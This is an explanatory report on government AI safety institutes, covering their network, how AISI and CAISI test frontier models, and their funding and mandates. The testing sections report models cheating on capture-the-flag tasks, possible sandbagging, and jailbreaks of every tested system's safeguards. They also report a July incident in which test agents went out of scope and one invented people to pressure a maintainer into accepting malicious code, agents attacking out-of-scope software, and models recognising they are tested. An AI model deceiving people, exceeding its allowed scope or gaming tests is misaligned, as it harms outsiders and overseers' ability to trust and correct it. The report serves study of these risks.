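# The AI Safety Institutes as an International Process: What They Do, Whom They Depend On and Who Is Left Out

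## What an AI safety institute is, and how the institutes came to form a network

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other governments followed, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

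The Network is not based on a treaty, and outside the EU its members mostly cannot compel an AI company to do anything. People disagree about whether a group made up largely of Western governments and their allies can serve as an international safety process. Part of the difficulty is that the members differ more than the Network's old name suggested. The EU's body is a regulator, Japan's mostly gathers and passes on the work of others, and Kenya has no institute.

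### Models and tests

Most of the institutes' work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes its definition of "frontier" from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The declaration applied the word to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, and to narrower systems with capabilities that could cause harm. This definition sets no fixed threshold, so an unchanged model can leave the frontier when more capable ones are released. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, was a frontier model at the time but no longer is.

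An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK institute's evaluations up to May 2024 examined whether models could help with cyberattacks and whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm. They also examined whether models could carry out sequences of actions on their own in ways that people might find hard to control, and whether users could get round the models' restrictions.

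Those restrictions, called safeguards, are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Suppose a chatbot could describe how to make a nerve agent, but a safeguard makes it refuse when someone asks. If the person disguises the request and gets the recipe anyway, that is a "jailbreak". Evaluations of the model's chemistry and of its refusals therefore measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

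Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. In an early example, Anthropic let the UK institute evaluate the safety of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and the US institute also received the results. Testing at this stage is useful because the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. The test itself does not block a release, so where no law applies, the developer decides whether to go ahead.

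The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, test it or remove its safeguards without the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute names two examples on its website, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and finds that they perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. Institutes can easily get access to open-weight models, but any problems they find are hard to remedy because a published model cannot be recalled.

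### What makes a body an institute

In October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues wrote, seven jurisdictions had something resembling an AI safety institute. They based their account on the institutes in the UK, the US and Japan, which they call the first wave. All three were technical institutions inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and without regulatory powers.

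The same paper also identifies research, standards and cooperation as the first wave's three functions, with evaluations central to all of them. Research produces the tests. A technical standard needs repeatable tests before it can define adequate performance. Test results also give governments common terms for discussing a risky model.

Araujo and colleagues think AI safety institutes have benefited from having no powers, because regulators need elaborate procedures and attract political fights, whereas a small body of specialists can hire well and keep up with a fast-moving field. They also think that belonging to government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since companies that refuse a voluntary test may face compulsion later. These two points are in slight tension, because if companies give access due to the prospect of regulation, an institute without powers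 depends on another part of its government to keep regulation a real possibility.

The definition should also be treated with care because it describes plans as much as practice. The paper presents it as a simplified snapshot and reports that only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations at that point, while the US had detailed plans and some signs of activity. A definition was still useful because, without one, the emerging network might have trouble setting criteria for membership, and countries outside it might feel unfairly excluded.

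The European Commission's AI Office helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, the Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to document their models and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to meet these obligations. The code is not legally binding, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act, while one that doesn't must prove compliance in a more burdensome way.

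The Office thus lacks one of the three features outright, and its mandate, which covers the whole European AI market, is far broader than the second feature allows. Its functions are closer to those of a safety institute, since it has a unit for AI safety, treats evaluation of general-purpose models as a core activity, and represents the EU among the institutes. Araujo and colleagues class it as contemporary with the first wave but distinct from it, which seems right.

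**Japan's institute.** Japan's institute fits the research function only loosely, even though it is one of the institutes on which the definition was based. It has a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers, but it had announced that it would not conduct research and development. Instead, it does the useful work of a coordinating body. Its role description covers surveying AI safety, examining evaluation methods, creating standards and acting as a hub for information from industry and universities. Araujo and colleagues place it "downstream" in the evaluations pipeline because it planned to use tests built by other institutes. It has also matched Japan's AI guidelines for business to the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

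Kenya has been a member of the network since its launch but has no institute. Philip Thigo, its Special Envoy for Technology, represented the country at the launch in San Francisco (Mabonga, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). Four months later, the Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) included a "national AI risk and safety institute" among the projects to develop.

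In July 2026 Kenya's AI safety institute was still a proposal. According to The Star's *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans data* (2026), a draft national policy provides for an institute that would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely deployed. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy* lists its planned tasks as model testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), benchmarking and incident tracking. The ministry's consultation on the draft ran from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026).

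The proposed Kenyan body would also work with a broader idea of safety than the first wave of institutes did. Its remit emphasises bias and ethical compliance, and several people the government interviewed for its 2025 strategy wanted a definition of AI safety that suited the Global South. Araujo and colleagues had guessed that a second wave of institutes, with more attention to the benefits of AI, might appeal to developing countries. Kenya's plans are some evidence for a second wave, though they do more to broaden the idea of safety than to add a focus on benefits.

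Like Kenya, Australia joined the network before it had an institute. It was a founding member in November 2024, but its government did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025 and expected it to start work in early 2026, according to MLex (2025). At the launch, all ten members had a government's authority to take part in technical talks about AI safety, but not all of them had an institute.

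| Member | Body and current name | Start | Host | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, due to operate from early 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Tester |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Tester |
| European Union | European AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Regulator |
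| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | Coordinator |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Coordinator |
| Kenya | None; draft policy of July 2026 proposes a Kenya AI Safety Institute | – | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy leads on the policy | No institute |
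| Republic of Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Tester |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024, when an existing research centre took on the role | Digital Trust Centre, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority designated | Tester |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tester |
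| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Tester |

The last column simplifies what these bodies do. CAISI's parent agency also publishes guidelines and works on standards, and the EU AI Office both evaluates and regulates models. Australia's AI Safety Institute says its goals are to test new models and applications, support regulators and shape international governance in Australia's interests.

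### From Bletchley to Seoul

The first institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan, which had led a G7 initiative on AI governance called the Hiroshima Process, followed in February 2024.

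Governments at a second summit, in Seoul, released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. The Network's founders later said their group built on this statement. They launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as first chair. Two days of technical discussion covered synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and other material), testing foundation models, and assessing risks from advanced systems.

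Three later meetings mark the Network's course:

- **Vancouver, 2025.** Directors met beside the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic conference, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists nine of the ten members as present, without Kenya.
- **San Diego, December 2025.** Beside NeurIPS, another large AI research conference, the members confirmed the Network's new name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
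- **Seoul, 2026.** The members met beside that year's International Conference on Machine Learning as they completed their first guidance document on best practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

The institutes were first announced at political summits, in front of heads of government and ministers. Since the San Francisco meeting, their directors have met alongside academic conferences, where they would naturally deal with researchers and companies.

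### What the members promised

The Network's founding text is a mission statement of about a page. In it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes itself as a forum for technical expertise, open to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". The second half of that phrase is what lets in a member such as Kenya. The members set themselves four areas of work:

- **Research.** They plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, together with the scientific community, and to share the most relevant results.
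- **Testing.** They plan to work towards common best practices for testing advanced systems, which "may include" joint tests and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations.
- **Guidance.** They plan to facilitate shared approaches to matters such as the interpretation of test results.
- **Inclusion.** They plan to engage countries at all levels of development by sharing information and technical tools.

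Each of the four items begins with "we plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the whole list is subject to the members' existing mandates. Taken literally, the statement commits members to very little. An institute could keep every test result to itself and say that sharing had not been appropriate without contradicting the text.

The statement's omissions matter more than its hedges. It provides for no budget, secretariat, timetable or voting rule. Members do not have to warn each other when they find a dangerous capability, and the statement sets no consequence for a failed test. It does not mention the companies that build AI models, so it leaves open how members will get access to the models and whether a member may pass on what a company has shown it. It also does not define "AI safety" or "advanced AI", which members with mandates as different as those of the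 EU and Japan could easily interpret differently.

Some of this looseness was probably unavoidable. The signatories were technical bodies, and most of them could not bind their own governments, let alone a company in another country. Araujo and colleagues point out that companies might not want sensitive data about their models to travel freely among several jurisdictions, and a firm promise to share results could have made voluntary access harder to obtain. A modest text was also one that ten quite different bodies could sign.

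The lack of membership rules is harder to explain in the same way. The statement mentions engaging "all regions of the world" but gives no criteria for admission and no procedure for other countries to apply. When the Network met in Seoul in 2026, its members were the same ten that had launched it.

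## How the institutes test an AI model

The Network's founding statement leaves testing to its members. AISI's tests are the easiest to follow because it publishes its methods and results at length. In November 2026 it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model from the American company OpenAI, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates the test to 10–13 November, shortly before the model's mid-month launch.

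### From choosing a risk to publishing a result

The institutes design each test around a kind of harm. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems in fields that include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Cyberattacks are probably the easiest of these to test realistically, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone and the testers can see whether it got in. Having a model help make a real pathogen would be too dangerous, so testers need substitutes in biology and chemistry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* mentions two: exams in scientific knowledge, on which models now beat PhD-level researchers, and studies of whether a model helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

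Next the testers build a task. AISI began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. It has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that it timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those.

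A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model has to cross a simulated network one step at a time. Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built. It took five months to build, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI planted no weakness in the network for the model to find. The model had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the fictional company's research systems.

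The testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text, so they connect it to software that runs its commands and returns the results. They also give it tools and set a limit on how many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, it can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this setup for one of AISI's earlier ranges. The model worked from a machine with a standard set of hacking tools and could use up to 100 million tokens. The software condensed the record of earlier steps when it grew too long.

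The token budget greatly affects the result. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it accepts that this understates what the newest can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. A model could also score low by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 AISI compared ten methods of detecting it.

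Zero Energy was simple to score because a model either recovers the password or doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered it in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used $168 worth of tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gave the time of its fastest run, just over five hours.

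A correct answer can mislead testers if the model reached it in a way they didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI looked for cheating in its capture-the-flag tests and found it in all five models it examined. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In some of these runs the model took shortcuts, and in others it broke explicit rules. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts as well as count the flags captured.

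Testers also make mistakes. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had missed the fault in its own review. The models still had no passwords and had to do the rest of the work, so the result is still valid, but for an easier network than AISI meant to build.

Finally, the institute tells the developer what it found and decides what to publish. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes "rapid feedback loops" in which the institutes report weaknesses and the company fixes them. Four days of testing so close to a launch leave little time for such fixes. The public learned of the Zero Energy result on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although the Prime Minister had seen the findings earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın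 yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

The NCSC published advice alongside the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours. A test that comes too late to affect a release can therefore still help people the model might endanger.

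AISI also gives away much of its testing software. In 2024 it released Inspect, the framework it uses to run evaluations. Inspect handles prompts, the model's use of tools, conversations of several turns, and grading by a second model. Later additions include a library of dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents (models that carry out many steps by themselves) from other computers, and a program called Inspect Scout for searching transcripts. Because the code is public, a developer, a university group or another institute can use it without asking permission. A new institute with little money can start from working tests instead of writing its own. Outsiders can also repeat a published evaluation if they have access to the model and AISI has released the tasks. AISI has good reason to keep some tasks private, since developers could otherwise train their models on the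 answers.

### With the safeguards off, and with them on

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public version. This is normal in a capability test, which aims to find the most a model could do for someone who had bypassed its restrictions. The Zero Energy result therefore doesn't show which requests the public version would carry out for an ordinary customer.

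In a safeguard test, the restrictions stay on and specialists try to get past them, usually measuring how much effort this takes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that AISI's specialists once needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, with a later generation of models. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested, though the protection varied between companies. Several hours is a real obstacle to a casual user but a small one to a well-funded group with comparable skills. Another team might need much more or much less time.

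The two kinds of test also go wrong in different ways. A model may fail a capability test only because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools, while its safeguards may hold only because the testers didn't think of an attack that would work. In both cases a success, meaning that the model completes the task or the testers breach the safeguards, is more informative than a failure. This makes it hard for an institute to certify a model as safe.

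Open-weight models need a different safeguard test, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models and found that it worked with little loss of other capabilities, but that further training might undo it. The durability of such a safeguard therefore matters as much as its strength at release.

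To judge a model, governments need to know both what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Weak safeguards do little harm if the model offers no more than a textbook does. They matter much more once a model can break into networks by itself, and AISI's own figures suggest that safeguards delay a skilled attacker but don't stop one.

### What ten attempts can show

Before Zero Energy, AISI's main cyber range was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attacker begins inside the network, explores it, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and ends by taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The scoring groups the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress.

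AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to AISI's first account and in 3 of 10 according to the May update. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

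Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A standard calculation, the exact 95% confidence interval for a proportion, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit each result reasonably well.

| Model | AISI's result | Complete attacks | Success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | First account | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
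| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The ranges overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in twenty attempts six to three or more unevenly about 37 times in 100. The counts of complete attacks therefore don't show that the newer version was better, and they certainly don't show how GPT-5.5 ranks against the first version.

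AISI had other evidence that Mythos Preview had improved. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had never finished it. AISI had warned in April, sensibly as it turned out, that this failure didn't mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A test result applies only to the version the institute tested, even when a later version has the same name, as happened here. A developer that keeps training a model after the test may release something more capable.

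One complete attack in ten attempts would have been enough to prove that Mythos Preview could take over this network without human help, and AISI saw three. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. Even at 7%, the low end of the estimate, ten attempts would give the attacker about an even chance. These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts, which was true in The Last Ones because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

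AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in. The next test, Zero Energy, had a network with stronger internal protections and automated security software. According to Diario TI, AISI thought that no public model would complete it in 2026. In December, AISI wrote that Zero Energy was solved the first time the institute used it.

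Twelve successes in twelve attempts are stronger evidence than three in ten, since they are consistent only with underlying success rates of about 74% or more. But the test network was small, with no security team watching, no cloud services, no real users and some of the standard Windows protections turned off. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the model's ability, which better tools or a human partner could increase, but the result is not a minimum success rate against real companies, many of which have defenders who would respond.

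More broadly, tests now become too easy faster than institutes can build new ones. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A cyber range that takes five months to build may be too easy on the day it opens, and an institute can't tell which new model is more dangerous from a test they all pass.

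### Actions that nobody requested

Testers can also study what a model tends to do when its instructions leave choices open. AISI found the most striking evidence of this by accident. In late July 2026 it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

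AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that in several cases the agent failed only because a person was vigilant.

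These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). Neither percentage should be treated as a general rate, because the runs weren't independent. One agent took most of the actions in a single long effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But other agents broke out of the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

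People could reasonably disagree about whether the agents disobeyed. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. AISI acknowledges that it never explicitly told them to leave the rest of the internet alone or not to deceive people. It had not thought this necessary with models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

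AISI next tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated versions of such a task in September, before the model's public release and with no connection to live systems. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

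The 29.2% figure needs careful interpretation because Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as a yes. A person might have done the same, but Astra did so even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5's result comes from a smaller set of scenarios, and that some runs used up their budget before the attack could finish. With more time, the rates might have been higher.

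A follow-up on the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that in simulation, most models sometimes attacked targets outside the test, and Mythos 5 did so most often. It also examined the written reasoning of models that held back. Some described the attack as harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. A model that cited obstacles may attack once it can overcome them, so two models with the same low rate of attacks could pose quite different risks. However, the written reasons were often mixed, and the researchers treat this part of the findings as only indicative.

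All of these results could be skewed if a model recognises that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September findings, and it can't yet say when the agents in July understood that they were dealing with real people. Hiding the test is hard. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together part of the institute's recent research, despite AISI's first attempts to prevent this.

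After July, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These changes protect outsiders, but the fewer real systems an agent can reach, the more its environment looks like a simulation, and the harder it is to learn how the agent would behave outside one.

### CAISI's tests, and what developers have changed

CAISI concentrates on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some in classified settings. Secrecy lets officials who know how weapons work question a model about things that no government would publish, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the method or the result. CAISI does publish some of its work, such as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

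The most detailed evidence that an institute's test led a developer to change something also comes from CAISI. In 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two unknown weaknesses. Together they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI cites the case among collaborations that produced "real-world security improvements".

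Two details weaken the case as evidence for pre-deployment testing. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it tested the security of the released version later, so customers were probably already using the product when CAISI found the weaknesses. CAISI also judged the weaknesses harmless at first and saw how an attacker could use them only after further analysis, so a team with four days might have stopped at the first judgement.

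OpenAI reports other changes in less detail. It says that joint tests with the institutes strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that internal and external testers tried to get round the model's restrictions, that it then made repairs, and that the model resists such attempts much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter cyber safeguards than the version AISI had tested. That difference is weak evidence that the testing influenced OpenAI, because AISI had deliberately tested a version without the usual protections, and OpenAI has not attributed the stricter safeguards to AISI's result.

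All of this testimony comes from a company that benefits if voluntary testing looks effective. The ChatGPT Agent case is still fairly convincing, because OpenAI had little to gain by publicising a serious flaw in its own product and described CAISI's findings in some detail. All the examples concern repairs to safeguards and product security. In these cases, no developer delayed a release or removed a dangerous ability from a model because of an institute's result, and neither AISI nor CAISI could have required either.

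## Who pays for the institutes and whom they answer to

The institutes depend on their governments for both funding and mandates, and a government can change either one without changing the other. In February 2025, for example, British ministers changed their institute's mandate but left its budget alone. Funding is easier to measure, although the figures that newspapers quote most often aren't comparable.

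### What the institutes cost

In a May 2026 article republished by The Indian Express, the New York Times reported that AISI had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and that CAISI had about $10 million in funding for the year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the article gives no period for AISI's.

Official accounts allow a fairer comparison. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) housed AISI until July 2026. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows £240 million set aside for AISI over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. At the New York Times's exchange rate, that is $80 million, eight times CAISI's figure. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, which would make the ratio nearly nine. The other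 £120 million in the New York Times's total is probably money that AISI and the taskforce before it had received since 2023.

Even the corrected ratio may slightly overstate AISI's advantage over CAISI, because CAISI sits inside NIST and can presumably call on scientists whom its own budget doesn't cover. Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its planned institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, so AISI's budget is much larger than the other two.

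AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the time DSIT published its accounts. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. If a hundred of them earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of a £60 million budget. Much of the rest presumably goes on computing power, contractors, other staff and grants. AISI reports more than £15 million in grant funding. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended, and new partners brought the project's total funding to £27 million in February 2026. Test runs can be cheap. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on the Zero Energy range used about $2,000 worth of tokens.

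The British money is also part of the funding for a plan to promote economic growth through AI. The government allocated it in June 2025 as part of a £2 billion settlement for this AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plan also provides up to £500 million, more than twice AISI's share, for a new Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI firms.

This arrangement gives AISI some protection, because a government with little interest in catastrophic risk might still pay for testing to reassure businesses that want to use AI. It could also put AISI under pressure to be reassuring, though there is little sign of that so far, since AISI reports getting past the safeguards of every system it has tested. The £240 million is planned but not guaranteed. DSIT had to agree its funding with the Treasury and Parliament each year, and a later government could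 reduce AISI's share without repealing any law.

### Institutes that ministers can move

AISI began as a taskforce and became a directorate of DSIT. No act of Parliament created it, so ministers can rename, redirect or move it by announcement, and they have now done all three.

The move came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, a week after the department laid its accounts before the House of Commons. A minister, Ruth Anderson, told the House of Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer who belongs to no party, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models by his estimate. Anderson confirmed that the £9.22 billion research budget of another DSIT body, UK Research and Innovation,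 would continue. The article reports no such promise about AISI's £240 million.

Being close to the Prime Minister could help AISI deliver its warnings more directly, but it also brings the institute closer to the people with the strongest political reasons to care what it warns about.

The executive likewise decided CAISI's present form, when the Commerce Department changed its name and tasks without new legislation. The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis, because renaming it wouldn't release the Commission from its duties under the AI Act. Other members of the Network have placed their institutes less directly under a minister. Korea's belongs to a public research institute, and Singapore's is a research centre designated by a government agency. This separation doesn't by itself give an institute legal protection, since an agency that designates a centre can usually designate another.

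Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that only legislation could give AISI the power to compel companies to share their models. Whether AISI should have a statutory footing is a separate question, though people sometimes confuse the two. Parliament could write AISI's tasks into law, protect it from sudden redirection and require it to publish, without giving it any new power over companies. It could instead give a minister the power to demand access on AISI's behalf, while leaving the institute as easy to reorganise as before.

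### Two new names

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, set up the British institute in 2023 to explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, narrowed this remit in February 2025 in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said his staff were scientists who studied the most serious emerging risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. He added that they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not looking into freedom of speech.

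Kyle also created a criminal misuse team, whose brief included fraud and child sexual abuse. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that he insisted the institute's work wouldn't change, although his department confirmed that the institute would no longer focus on bias or free speech. In a written statement to the Commons later that month, which Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) reproduces, he said the new name better described priorities the team had "always focused on".

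Those claims conflict less than they seem to. None of the evaluations that Araujo and colleagues listed for AISI up to May 2024 dealt with bias, so the institute may have had little work on the subject to stop. But Kyle did rule out work that Sunak had promised and that the institute might have taken up later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, complained that nobody had explained who would deal with these harms if AISI did not.

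Much of AISI's other work continued after the change of name, including its research on loss of control. Kyle defended that research in *Letter AI Security Institute*, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI also kept studying effects on society that few people would call security issues. In 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. In February 2026 it began a partnership with the voice-AI company ElevenLabs on the security and social effects of synthetic voices. According to Westminster Brief, the government told the House of Lords that month that AISI was supporting a new AI and the Future of Work Unit, which monitors the effects of AI on jobs.

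The institute now helps to study whether AI will reduce hiring, though it is not allowed to study whether a hiring program discriminates. The word "security" doesn't explain why one topic is allowed and the other isn't. A simpler explanation is that ministers wanted help with employment and wanted to avoid arguments about bias and free speech.

The United States followed in June 2025, renaming its institute CAISI, but with a different emphasis. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the change as a turn towards innovation and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, added the assessment of foreign AI systems, and asked CAISI to help guard American technology against burdensome regulation by other governments.

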